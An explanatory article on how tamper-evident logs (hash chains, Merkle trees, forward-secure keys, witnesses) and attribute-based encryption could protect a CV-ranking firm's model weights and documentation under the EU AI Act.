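# Tamper-proof records and access-controlled encryption for protecting the technical data of high-risk AI systems

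## The technical data of a high-risk AI system and who could leak it

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, puts strict duties on companies whose AI systems make or shape serious decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan. The Act calls these high-risk AI systems. A company that builds one holds its core technical data, meaning whatever would let a rival copy the system: the numbers the model learned in training (its weights), the data it learned from, the source code, the design records, and the technical documentation the law requires.

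Proposals for preventing leaks often combine two measures. The first is a record of who opened which file and when, which nobody can alter without detection. It is commonly called tamper-proof, but "tamper-evident" is more accurate because the record reveals alterations and does not prevent them. The second is attribute-based encryption, which lets only people who satisfy a stated rule, such as "auditor AND project 17", decrypt a file. Many proposals put the record on a blockchain, a log that many computers keep jointly under a rule for agreeing on the next entry.

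How much tamper-proof records and access-controlled encryption help depends on what the data is, who is already allowed to open it, and which copies the law requires the company to make.

### What makes a system high-risk

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. A system can qualify in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, if an outside body must check that product before sale. Medical devices and lifts are among these products. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, including biometrics, education, policing and the courts. The employment entry includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate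 candidates".

Neither route depends on a model's size or ability. A small model that ranks CVs is high-risk, while a far stronger one that drafts advertising copy is not, although the makers of large general-purpose models have separate duties elsewhere in the Act. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal details is hard to describe as anything but profiling. The software is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The Commission had not adopted the final version by 20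 November 2026.

The duties do not apply yet. The Act was originally due to apply them to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because the technical standards and national authorities were late. Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, noted that the underlying duties remained the same when the change took effect on 27 July. The new dates are fixed, so a further delay in the standards will not move them.

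Under a grace period, a firm that put the first unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that design without the new duties until it changes the design significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A firm that launched a CV-ranking system in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could therefore reach 2028 without having written the documentation described below.

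### A firm that ranks CVs

Suppose a firm sells a system that ranks job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Software extracts the facts from a CV and a job description, turns each into a list of numbers, compares the lists to score the match, and produces a shortlist from which a recruiter chooses.

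The firm's model has 7 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, so the weights take up 14 GB. They fit on a cheap memory stick, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in just under two minutes. The firm also has a training set of old applications with the recruiters' decisions on them, its source code and a technical file. Forty engineers work on the product. The firm keeps the files on servers rented from a cloud host. It has hired an auditor to examine the system, and a national authority can demand to see it. Customers send in CVs and get rankings back, but they never receive the model.

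| Item | What a thief gains |
|---|---|
| Weights | A working model at once, to run or adapt without limit. For a common type of model, publicly available code may be enough to run it. |
| Training data | The means to train a new model, perhaps a better one, from recruiters' judgments that took years to collect. Also the applicants' personal details. |
| Source code | The parsing, scoring and training procedures, plus a view of the live service's weak points. |
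| Design records | The results of experiments that failed, which spare a rival the cost of repeating them. |
| Technical documentation | A readable account of the design, the data sources and the security measures, short enough to photograph. |
| Operating logs | If they keep inputs and outputs, CVs paired with scores: personal data, and ready-made examples for training an imitation. |

The logs are a by-product, not part of the design, but a thief can use them much like training data to imitate the system.

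A firm cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. They keep working on the thief's machine and lose value only as the firm trains better versions. The training data probably loses value more slowly, since it can be used to train any number of later models. The many firms that rent a closed model from a supplier have no weights to lose, but everything else in the table is still exposed.

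### The copies that the law creates

Some of this material exists in one place only because the Act requires it. Article 11 obliges the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to write technical documentation before the first sale and to keep it current. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. In the amended text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they include:

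- the general logic of the algorithms, the key design choices and the reasons for them;
- the architecture and the computing resources that went into development;
- where the training data came from, and how the firm selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the test procedures, with dated and signed reports;
- the cybersecurity measures in place.

The technical file comes close to explaining how to build the system, and it also describes the system's security measures. The European Commission's *Recital 71*, part of the Act's preamble, likewise has the file cover algorithms, data, training and testing. Annex IV does not include the weights or the source code, and smaller firms may use a simplified form. Even so, the file gathers into one document knowledge that would otherwise be spread across code comments, chat threads and engineers' memories, and a non-specialist can steal that document. Article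 18 requires the firm to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market, which is probably longer than the model will be in use. Member states must also decide how the file stays available if the firm goes bankrupt.

Copies then spread outside the firm. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and under Article 22 that representative also holds the technical documentation for ten years. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the new provider. The original provider must then give it enough documentation to assess compliance, as well as technical access for testing. Original providers that clearly ruled out high-risk use are exempt, but a firm that sells CV ranking can hardly claim this exemption. The article leaves trade-secret law intact. A provider that refuses to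 share in order to protect its secrets still risks a fine, which Legal 500 puts at up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the article's cooperation duties.

Authorities have wider rights. Under Article 21 they can demand, with reasons, the operating logs and whatever documentation shows that the system complies. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate, within the limits of what their tasks require. Source code is harder to get, because the authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions, one of which is that it needs the code. The provisions on data and source code do not mention weights by name. Article 75a goes further for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose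 model. The Office may order access to the system itself, require the company to retain data, and appoint outside experts to help.

Officials who receive any of this under Article 21 must follow the confidentiality obligations in Article 78. These obligations give the firm a legal complaint if an official leaks the file, but they do not technically protect the copy on the official's laptop.

The Act covers the security of the firm's own systems only briefly. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, with measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It lists "confidentiality attacks" among the AI-specific threats to address where appropriate, but does not mention encryption. The article focuses on outsiders who tamper with a system. An engineer who has permission to open the weights and copies them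 is neither unauthorised nor a third party, and alters nothing.

### What the required logs record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the purpose of these logs as "traceability of the functioning" of the system. The relevant events are those that help to identify risks, monitor the product after sale and supervise its operation, so the requirement is not a legal basis for access records.

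For the CV firm, such a log would show that a certain version of the model scored a certain application at 10:42 and ranked it fourth. If an engineer copies the 14 GB weights file from storage that evening, the log will not record it, because the ranking system is not involved in the copying. A non-binding guide to records from AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, is slightly more relevant because it lists user authentication and attempts at unauthorised access among possible log contents. But this guide, too, is about records of how an AI system behaves, and an engineer with permission to access the file makes no unauthorised attempt. Customers who run the system must also keep any logs under their control, so some of the applicant data may be stored in two places.

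One provision, Article 4a, does require something like an access record. It lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they must apply "strict controls and documentation of the access". If the firm checks whether its ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, it has to document access to the ethnicity data. The duty does not cover the weights, the code or the technical file.

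Articles 11 to 19 of the AI Act, which cover documentation, logs, security and retention, do not require tamper-proof or even tamper-evident records. The idea comes from guidance, such as AESIA's recommendation that logs be "not tampered with by unauthorized users". *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's duties into concrete checks and lists "tamper-evident logs" under human oversight, but it takes that check from an audit manual by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, and not from the Act. Proposals to use a blockchain for AI Act compliance therefore offer more than these articles require. Harmonised standards could change this, because a firm that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Two drafts on logging, prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, were still in development when AESIA revised its guide in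 December 2025.

Hiring an auditor is also the firm's own choice. Some high-risk systems must pass an assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, before they are sold. Among the Annex III uses, the European Union's amending regulation provides designation codes for such assessors only in biometrics. A CV-ranking firm assesses its own system, so if it hires an auditor to reassure customers, it lets one more outsider read its files without being legally required to.

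### Hashes, encryption and signatures

Both kinds of protection rest on four standard tools.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns an input of any size, from a one-line log entry to 14 GB of weights, into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Someone who recorded the hash of the weights last month can recompute it today to check whether the file has changed. This check is unreliable if the person who altered the file could also replace the recorded hash.

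**Symmetric encryption** uses one secret key both to scramble a file and to restore it. It is fast enough for very large files, but everyone who needs the file also needs the key, which must reach each of them safely.

**Public-key encryption** uses a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Because public-key encryption is slow, systems generally encrypt the file with a fresh symmetric key, called the data key, and encrypt only that key with the public key. To share the 14 GB file with an auditor, the firm encrypts the 32-byte data key with her public key and doesn't have to re-encrypt the file.

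A **digital signature** uses a key pair the other way around. The signer applies the private key to the hash of a document, and anyone with the public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not who that person was, so a signature made with a stolen key also passes the check.

### Four aims and five adversaries

Protecting technical data can mean any of four things. Secrecy means only permitted people can read the data. Integrity means the data has not changed since its owner stored it. Detection means the firm learns of a leak or an alteration soon enough to act. Proof after the event means the firm can convince somebody who does not trust it, such as a court or an authority, of what happened.

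A system can provide some of these protections without the others. Suppose one of the forty engineers copies the weights on the last Friday before moving to a rival. Encryption does not stop her, because she has a key for her work. An integrity check does not reveal the copying either, because the original file and its hash are unchanged. Detection depends on someone noticing that this Friday's entry in the access record differs from the two hundred ordinary ones before it. For proof, the firm needs a record that neither it nor the engineer could have edited, and even that record shows only that she opened the file, not where the copy went. Detection therefore requires someone to read the log regularly, even if it is an ordinary one, while strong proof requires a tamper-evident log.

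Who the adversary is matters just as much, and the CV firm faces five.

The *outside thief* has no access rights. He gets in with a stolen password or through a software flaw, or he takes a backup disk. Encryption works best against this adversary, as long as he does not also get the keys.

The *engineer with access* passes every check because the checks are designed to let her work. Almost every theft by an employee starts with this kind of access. The firm can control how many of the forty employees can open the complete weights and how much each of them can take.

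A *system administrator* at the firm or the cloud host may have no reason to work with the model, but he runs the machines that enforce the permissions and store the log. Unless something outside his control prevents it, he can grant himself access, read the file and delete the log entry that records it.

The auditor and the official at the national authority are *outside recipients*, who lawfully receive a copy of the technical data. The copy is then stored on computers that the firm does not manage, and the firm's access record ends at the handover. A recipient who leaks the data through carelessness does as much damage as one who leaks it on purpose.

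The *competitor who only uses the product* buys a subscription, submits tens of thousands of CVs and trains its own model on the resulting rankings. It never accesses a protected file, so encryption doesn't stop it and the access record doesn't show it. The Article 12 logs may well contain all its queries, but they look like a large customer's ordinary use.

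## Records that reveal tampering

At the CV firm, the administrator of the log server can edit the access records as easily as any other text. If the log is tamper-evident, he can still edit them, but anyone who kept a short summary of the log from before the edit can detect the change because the summary no longer matches the log.

A truly tamper-proof log would prevent edits, which software alone cannot do. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that cryptography can at best guarantee that somebody detects a deletion. Preventing one requires storage that nobody can overwrite, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. Recent systems use special hardware instead. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe two that send each event to write-once storage as it happens, and one that protects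 the log's memory with a feature of certain Intel processors. The computer has to wait for every entry, and the special hardware makes these systems impractical on cloud servers, where the CV firm keeps its files. An outsider must also trust the device and whoever has physical control of it.

Encrypting a log or backing it up does not by itself show whether someone has tampered with it. Encryption hides the entries from readers, but an administrator who holds the key can decrypt, edit and re-encrypt them, and one without the key can still delete the file. A backup preserves an old copy, but if it later differs from the log and the same administrator controls both, nobody can tell which is the original.

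Someone also has to make the comparison. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, include this in their definition, so a log is not tamper-evident if its owner knows that nobody will ever check a new entry.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before. Write e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on for the entries, H for the hash function, and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, usually all zeros, and each step computes

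hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ).

h₈ summarises the first eight entries in 32 bytes. If the administrator changes e₃, h₃ changes, and because h₃ is part of the input to h₄, every later value changes too. An auditor who wrote down h₈ before the change can recompute the chain and will get a different value. To escape detection, the administrator would need two different logs that end in the same value. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) uses this formula to link audit records of AI systems in medicine and finance, and proves that anyone who found two such logs would also have found two inputs with the same hash.

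Hash chains are slow to check. To show that e₃ belongs to the log that ends in h₈, the firm has to hand over data on every entry from the third to the last. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving a single randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events takes about 800 MB of data. Their own design used 3 KB.

It builds on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Suppose the log holds eight access records, and record 3 reads "Friday 18:52, engineer 17 opened the weights". The log server hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The administrator then changes "engineer 17" to "engineer 23".

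| Level | Hashes | Hash that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | A1, A2, A3, A4, A5, A6, A7, A8 | A3 |
| Pairs | B1–2, B3–4, B5–6, B7–8 | B3–4 |
| Fours | C1–4, C5–8 | C1–4 |
| Root | R | R |

Four of the fifteen hashes change, including the root, so anyone who kept the old root can see that the log is different.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the firm sends an auditor the record and three hashes: A4, B1–2 and C5–8. The auditor hashes the record to get A3, combines it with A4 to get B3–4, combines that with B1–2 to get C1–4, and combines that with C5–8. If the result equals the root she already holds, the record is in the log exactly as she received it. The three hashes, called an inclusion proof, take up 96 bytes, and she does not read any of the other seven records.

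Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a log of this kind, built for the actions of AI agents, and reports a measured proof size of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries. That is 14 hashes, as expected for a log with between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴ entries.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, requires a 0 byte in front of every record before it is hashed and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, a forger could pass off A3 and A4 joined together as a record, and the hashes would still match. The hashes can also leak private information. A4 is the hash of somebody else's access record, and with only forty engineers and a handful of files,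 an auditor could work out that record by hashing every plausible entry until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents such guessing.

A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor kept the root, C1–4, from when the log had four records. The log now has eight, and the firm sends her the new root and C5–8. She combines C1–4 with C5–8 and compares the result with the new root. If anyone had altered one of the first four records, the two would differ. This consistency proof needs more hashes when the old size is not a power of two. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, going from three records to seven takes four hashes. Their upper limit for a log of 1,048,576 records is 21 hashes.

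### Signatures and changing keys

The firm signs the root together with the number of records and the time, and the auditor keeps this signed summary. The firm cannot easily deny that it vouched for that version of the log. If it later signs a summary that is inconsistent with the earlier one, the two summaries are evidence that any third party can check.

Signed summaries do not protect the newest entries. If the firm sends out a summary every hour, an intruder who takes over the log server at 2:50 can edit everything since two o'clock and rebuild the tree, because hashing requires no secret. Storing a secret key on the server does not help if he can steal the key too. Schneier and Kelsey solved this with a key that changes after every entry:

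1. Before the first entry, the server and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key K₀.
2. For entry j, the server extends the hash chain and uses the current key Kⱼ to compute a tag on the new chain value. The tag is a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can produce.
3. The server hashes Kⱼ to get the next key, Kⱼ₊₁, and overwrites Kⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds K₅₀₁. He can compute every later key, but the hash function cannot practically be reversed, so he cannot recover K₅₀₀ or any earlier key and cannot forge the tags on the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has K₀, so it can recompute every key and check every tag. The server also derives an encryption key for each entry from Kⱼ, so the intruder cannot read the older entries. Because that derivation also uses the entry's type, the trusted machine can give an auditor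 the keys to some types of entry and withhold the rest.

Cryptographers call this property forward security. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001), whose first version also dates from 1998, gives formal definitions and proofs for it and applies it to access logs.

Forward security protects only entries made before the break-in, because an intruder who controls the server can make it record whatever he wants. The break-in leaves a reliable trace only if the server tags the relevant entries before he gains full control. Many loggers queue events in memory and process them moments later, and Zhao and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which attackers altered the queue before it was processed. Their system, Nitro, tags each event inside the core of the operating system as it occurs and replaces the key immediately.

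### Missing entries

An attacker can easily cut off the end of a log, because a hash chain without its last fifty entries is still a correct, shorter chain. A signed summary held outside the firm exposes the cut if it gives a higher count than the log now contains. For entries newer than the last summary, the changing key can help only if the system stores its tags carefully. KennyLoggings, an earlier tamper-evident logger, saved every tag in readable form beside the entries. According to Zhao and colleagues, an intruder can delete the recent entries, present the matching older tag as the current one, and succeed every time. Nitro keeps a running tag in memory and occasionally saves a copy, encrypted with a one-time value that the server can no longer reproduce. An intruder cannot recover an old tag from these copies, but the auditor can recompute them to find a point up to which the log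 is intact.

Schneier and Kelsey's design also has a closing entry, which the server writes with its last key before destroying that key. If a log has no closing entry, someone may have cut it short. But a power failure can also stop the server from writing the entry, so its absence justifies an investigation but does not by itself prove tampering.

An event that was never recorded is harder to detect than a deleted entry because it leaves no gap in the log's numbering. A signed receipt helps someone who wants the event on record, since she can later demand the entry and its inclusion proof, but an engineer stealing the model's weights doesn't want a record. Only a source outside the log can expose the omission, such as a traffic meter at the cloud host that shows 14 GB leaving the network on a night with no matching entry. Even a complete log may not reveal the theft if opening the weights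 is part of the engineer's job.

A log can also preserve false entries. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the entry will be under the password owner's name.

### Rewritten and forked histories

The firm itself may want to change the record, for instance after a court asks who had access to applicants' data. The firm has every entry and the signing key, and it also has K₀ if it owns the "trusted" machine, as it often does. It can delete record 3, rebuild the tree and sign new summaries for every past hour, and the new log will pass every internal check. Zhang's system does not defend against this either, because a user with full control of the computer can stop the program, change the database and rebuild the tree.

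A summary sent outside the firm exposes any later rewriting of the records it covers. The firm can still alter entries made since the last summary was sent without being detected, up to an hour's worth if summaries go out hourly. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting signed summary to auditors immediately.

A firm that sends out summaries regularly can still keep two histories. It shows the auditor a log that includes Friday's entry and shows the national authority one that does not. Each log only ever grows, so each recipient gets valid signatures and consistency proofs, and neither can find anything wrong alone. This is called a fork or split view. Every later root depends on all earlier records, so the two versions can never merge, and the firm has to maintain both for as long as anyone checks. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026),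 a draft standard for logs of messaging keys, calls such a fork "permanent and easily detectable", but detection depends on the two recipients comparing their summaries.

Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", which means that two different histories cannot end in the same hash. Despite the property's name, the proof does not rule out forks, in which different histories end in different hashes.

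A witness is an outside party that routinely makes the comparison. It remembers the last summary it signed. When the firm produces a new summary, it sends the witness that summary and a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the new log extends the old one. Auditors accept only summaries that enough witnesses have signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and every auditor requires four signatures. To support two histories, the firm needs eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If auditors required only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough. The calculation assumes that all auditors use the same five witnesses. If the auditor and the authority trust separate groups, the firm can show each group a different history.

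A witness sees only the root and the number of records, so the firm reveals little more than how busy its log is. The firm's auditor, a trade association or another company could act as a witness. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines enter each other's latest chain values in their own logs. If two firms did this, neither could secretly rewrite its old records without the other's help. A public blockchain can also serve as one of the witnesses, and *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes how this works for a log of software signatures. Shared witness services are still new. transparency.dev, a site for open-source logging tools, lists test witnesses run by Google and a production version still in preparation.

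### Certificate Transparency

The best-known large system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which protects website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that a website uses to prove its identity to a browser, and organisations called certification authorities issue them. If an authority mistakenly issues a certificate for a bank's address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible. According to Zhang, it now protects billions of certificates.

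The authority submits each new certificate to one or more public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that serves as a promise to include the certificate. Major browsers reject certificates without such timestamps. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, check the new entries for certificates the owner never requested. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later ask the log's operator for an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence of misconduct. The logs make it likely that a site's owner will find out about a bad certificate, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

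Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can still fork, showing different versions to different clients, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Valsorda, an engineer who designed a cheaper version of the certificate logs, explains that clients of newer logs descended from Certificate Transparency check the inclusion proof itself instead of accepting a promise, and have stronger protection against forks.

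Public logs of this size are affordable. A log of the newer, cheaper design costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security books and newsletters. Aas announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, would close its older logs, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only logs of the newer design.

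Outsiders have to download a log to check it, and this can be the harder part. In June 2026 the authority DigiCert was about to shut down several old logs. In the mailing-list thread *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (2026), a participant complained that they were so hard to download that nobody could copy them between the announcement and the closure. Rick Roos replied for DigiCert that it would postpone part of the shutdown and raise the limit to five requests per second on each server.

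The CV firm's access records are private, so the public can't check them as website owners check certificate logs, but the firm can still borrow two ideas. Browsers deal with omission by refusing certificates that lack a timestamp, and the firm's key server could likewise refuse to release a file's key until the log has returned a receipt. Website owners look for their own names in the logs, and each engineer could receive a weekly list of the accesses recorded under hers. She would notice any access she hadn't made, which would help detect a thief using her password but not theft by the engineer herself.

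### The cost of saving every entry

A log can also lose entries by accident. Operating systems usually hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. If the server releases a file before the access record reaches the disk, a power failure in between erases the record. Hashes and signatures can't recover it, and the stored log has no gap where it was lost, although a receipt would show that it existed. The server can avoid this by waiting until the entry is on disk before releasing the file, but this slows every request.

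*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured that delay with a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2. Beshane acknowledges that the software released for an earlier version could not reproduce its claimed performance, and V2 is a smaller rebuild. For each request to an AI system, it applies a fixed policy, gives the decision the next number in a single sequence, and appends a record to a log with a hash of the request instead of its text. It then returns a signed receipt stating whether the record is safely on disk. If a write fails, the program stops, because skipping a number would leave a gap in the sequence. After a crash, it discards an unfinished last record but rejects a log with any other damage.

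A separate process gathers the records into Merkle trees and signs each root together with the record count, the time range and the hash of the previous signed statement. Sealing 100,000 records this way took 97 milliseconds, and checking one inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds. Saving the records took far longer. The tests ran on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers and requests of 2,048 bytes.

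| What the program does before it answers | Median delay | Slowest 1% take at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy, keeps no record | 0.9 µs | 3.1 µs | 1,717,597 |
| Writes and signs a record, may still be in memory | 141.9 µs | 238 µs | 27,193 |
| Waits until the record's data is on disk | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Waits until data and file details are on disk | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

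Waiting for the disk cut the rate from about 27,193 requests a second to about 242. More workers did not help, because the program saves records one at a time to keep them in order. The wait grew from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 16 with four and 32 with eight, while the total stayed near 243 requests a second. These figures come from one computer, and another disk could give quite different ones. Beshane also did not test saving several records in one disk operation, a common way for databases to reduce this delay.

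The slow mode is fast enough for access records. At 242 entries a second, the log could record almost 21 million a day, and forty engineers opening files will produce a tiny fraction of that.

Beshane lists the attacks that the prototype does not address. An attacker with full control of the machine can replace the code, keys, logs and checking tools together, or restore an older, valid copy of the whole log. Someone with the signing key can present two different histories without being caught unless an outside observer compares them. A program that bypasses the guarded entry point to reach the AI model leaves no record. The signature also does not prove that the policy or the model ran correctly.

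Operating-system logs are much busier because they record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data over a network. These logs help against theft because they can show an engineer copying the weights whatever program she uses, but a busy server generates so many events that the logging software may drop some. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, repeating each experiment 30 times. QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident logger for this purpose, lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, while Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%.

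Adding cryptography to an existing fast logger did not work well. eAudit, which has no tamper protection, lost at most 4.9% of its data in these tests. With Nitro's tagging method added, it lost between 10% and 52%. Nitro does better because its designers planned the logging and the cryptography together. Each processor core has its own key and tags its own events, so the cores do not wait for one another. Entries are also small, averaging 24 bytes in one test, against 850 for the standard Linux logger. Nitro improved on QuickLog2's performance 10- to 25-fold under heavy load and 2- to 10-fold on everyday programs such as a web browser.

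Losing even a few log entries matters, because a thief would want entries to go missing. If the system drops an entry before tagging it, the log will still look intact. If it drops one after tagging it, an auditor who recomputes the running tag will find a mismatch that looks like tampering.

A power failure or other crash would also erase about the last second of Nitro's log, because Nitro keeps tagged entries in memory for about that long before saving them. The reason for the delay is that an intruder with full control could alter the disk just as easily as the memory, which is sound reasoning for intruders but doesn't cover crashes.

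The CV firm could use a different method for each kind of event. Few people open the complete weights, so the firm can make them wait until the access record is on disk and a witness has signed a summary that includes it. The firm cannot do this for every system call, so a fast logger that may lose its last second of entries is more realistic for those.

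## Encryption that enforces an access rule

The CV firm can protect its 14 GB of weights with ordinary cryptography. It encrypts them with a data key and stores them on its rented storage. It keeps the data key on a key server, a separate machine with a list of the people allowed to have the key, so a thief who copies only the storage cannot read the weights. When an engineer needs the weights, she logs in to the key server. The server checks the list, writes an access record and sends her the data key, and her computer decrypts the file.

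The key server's administrator can read every file, regardless of the access list, and nobody can open a new file while the server is down. Many organisations also leave the keys with the company that stores the data. Venema, Alpár and Hoepman (2022), in *Systematizing core properties of pairing-based attribute-based encryption to uncover remaining challenges*, point out that such a company in effect decides who gets access, so its customers must place a great deal of trust in it.

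Attribute-based encryption (ABE) replaces the list with a rule inside the encrypted file. The firm encrypts its technical file under the rule "(auditor AND project 17) OR weights-custodian". A key authority, which can be an office within the firm, gives each person a private key for their attributes, such as "auditor" and "project 17". Decryption produces the data key only if those attributes satisfy the rule, so the firm does not have to rely on a program to check the rule and refuse access. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, describes this as moving the authorisation decision out of the access-control software and into the protected data or the keys.

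### Passwords, roles and public keys

A server uses a password to check who is requesting data, but the server still controls access, so an intruder who takes it over does not need the password. Role-based access control gives permissions to roles such as "auditor" instead of to named people. Attribute-based access control also uses other properties, such as a person's project or the time of day. In most systems a server enforces these rules, whereas attribute-based encryption (ABE) enforces them mathematically, through the encryption itself.

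Plain public-key encryption needs no such server either, but the firm has to know the recipients in advance. If it later hires an auditor, someone who has the data key must encrypt that key again for her. Under ABE, the key authority issues her a private key with the right attributes, and that key also opens files the firm encrypted before hiring her.

Under ABE, a user typically contacts the key authority once, when she joins, and can then decrypt without asking anyone. Venema and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for a firm that also wants access records. A key server records access when an engineer requests the data key, and ABE removes that request. She can copy the encrypted file to a laptop and open it at home a month later, and no log will record that she opened it. The firm can still record who downloads the encrypted file, or it can keep the encrypted data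 key on a server that logs each request, but then it depends on an online server again. Proposals that combine ABE with tamper-evident records have to choose between these two options.

### Rules on the file and rules in the key

In the example, the access rule is attached to the file and checked against the reader's attributes. Cryptographers call this ciphertext-policy ABE, and it suits the technical file because whoever encrypts the file decides who may read it.

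Key-policy ABE reverses the arrangement, so that the file has labels and each private key contains a rule about labels. *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* (Goyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2006) applied it to sharing audit logs. The CV firm could label each encrypted access record with the file and the month, then give its auditor a key with the rule "weights AND March", which would let her read only those entries. The person who encrypts a record chooses only its labels, and has to trust the key authority to issue keys with sensible rules.

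### Splitting a secret along the rule

*Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) presented the first ciphertext-policy scheme. For each file, the encrypting computer picks a secret random number s and splits it into shares, one for each attribute in the rule. Anyone whose attributes satisfy the rule has enough shares to use s.

An OR passes the same number to both sides, because either side alone should be enough. The weights-custodian's share is therefore s itself. An AND needs two shares that are useless separately, so the computer picks a second random number t and gives "auditor" the share s + t and "project 17" the share s + 2t. These are two points on a straight line that starts at s. One point fits infinitely many lines, while two points fix the line and with it the starting value. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second gives

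2(s + t) − (s + 2t) = s.

With the toy values s = 40 and t = 7, the rule splits as follows.

| Part of the rule | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rule (OR) | s | 40 |
| "auditor AND project 17" | s | 40 |
| "auditor" | s + t | 47 |
| "project 17" | s + 2t | 54 |
| "weights-custodian" | s | 40 |

The auditor on project 17 computes 2 · 47 − 54 = 40. The same line works for a rule such as "two of these three managers", since a third manager can have the share s + 3t and any two points determine the line. For "three of five", the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

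The file cannot contain the shares as readable numbers, or anyone could take the custodian's share, 40. The rest of the scheme hides each share and ties it to an attribute.

### From setup to decryption

The hiding uses a kind of arithmetic in which anyone can quickly raise a public value g to a secret power a, but nobody knows a practical way to get a back from g^a. Multiplying two such values adds their exponents. The scheme also needs a *pairing*, an operation e that takes two hidden numbers and multiplies them without revealing either:

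e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab).

The pairing's output belongs to a second set of values that the pairing does not accept as input, so nobody can pair it again to multiply in a third number. A hash function H turns each attribute's name into a value that the pairing does accept.

During setup, the key authority picks two secret numbers, α and β. It publishes g, h = g^β and e(g, g)^α, and keeps β and g^α as its master key. The master key lets the authority make a decryption key for any set of attributes, so it can open any file.

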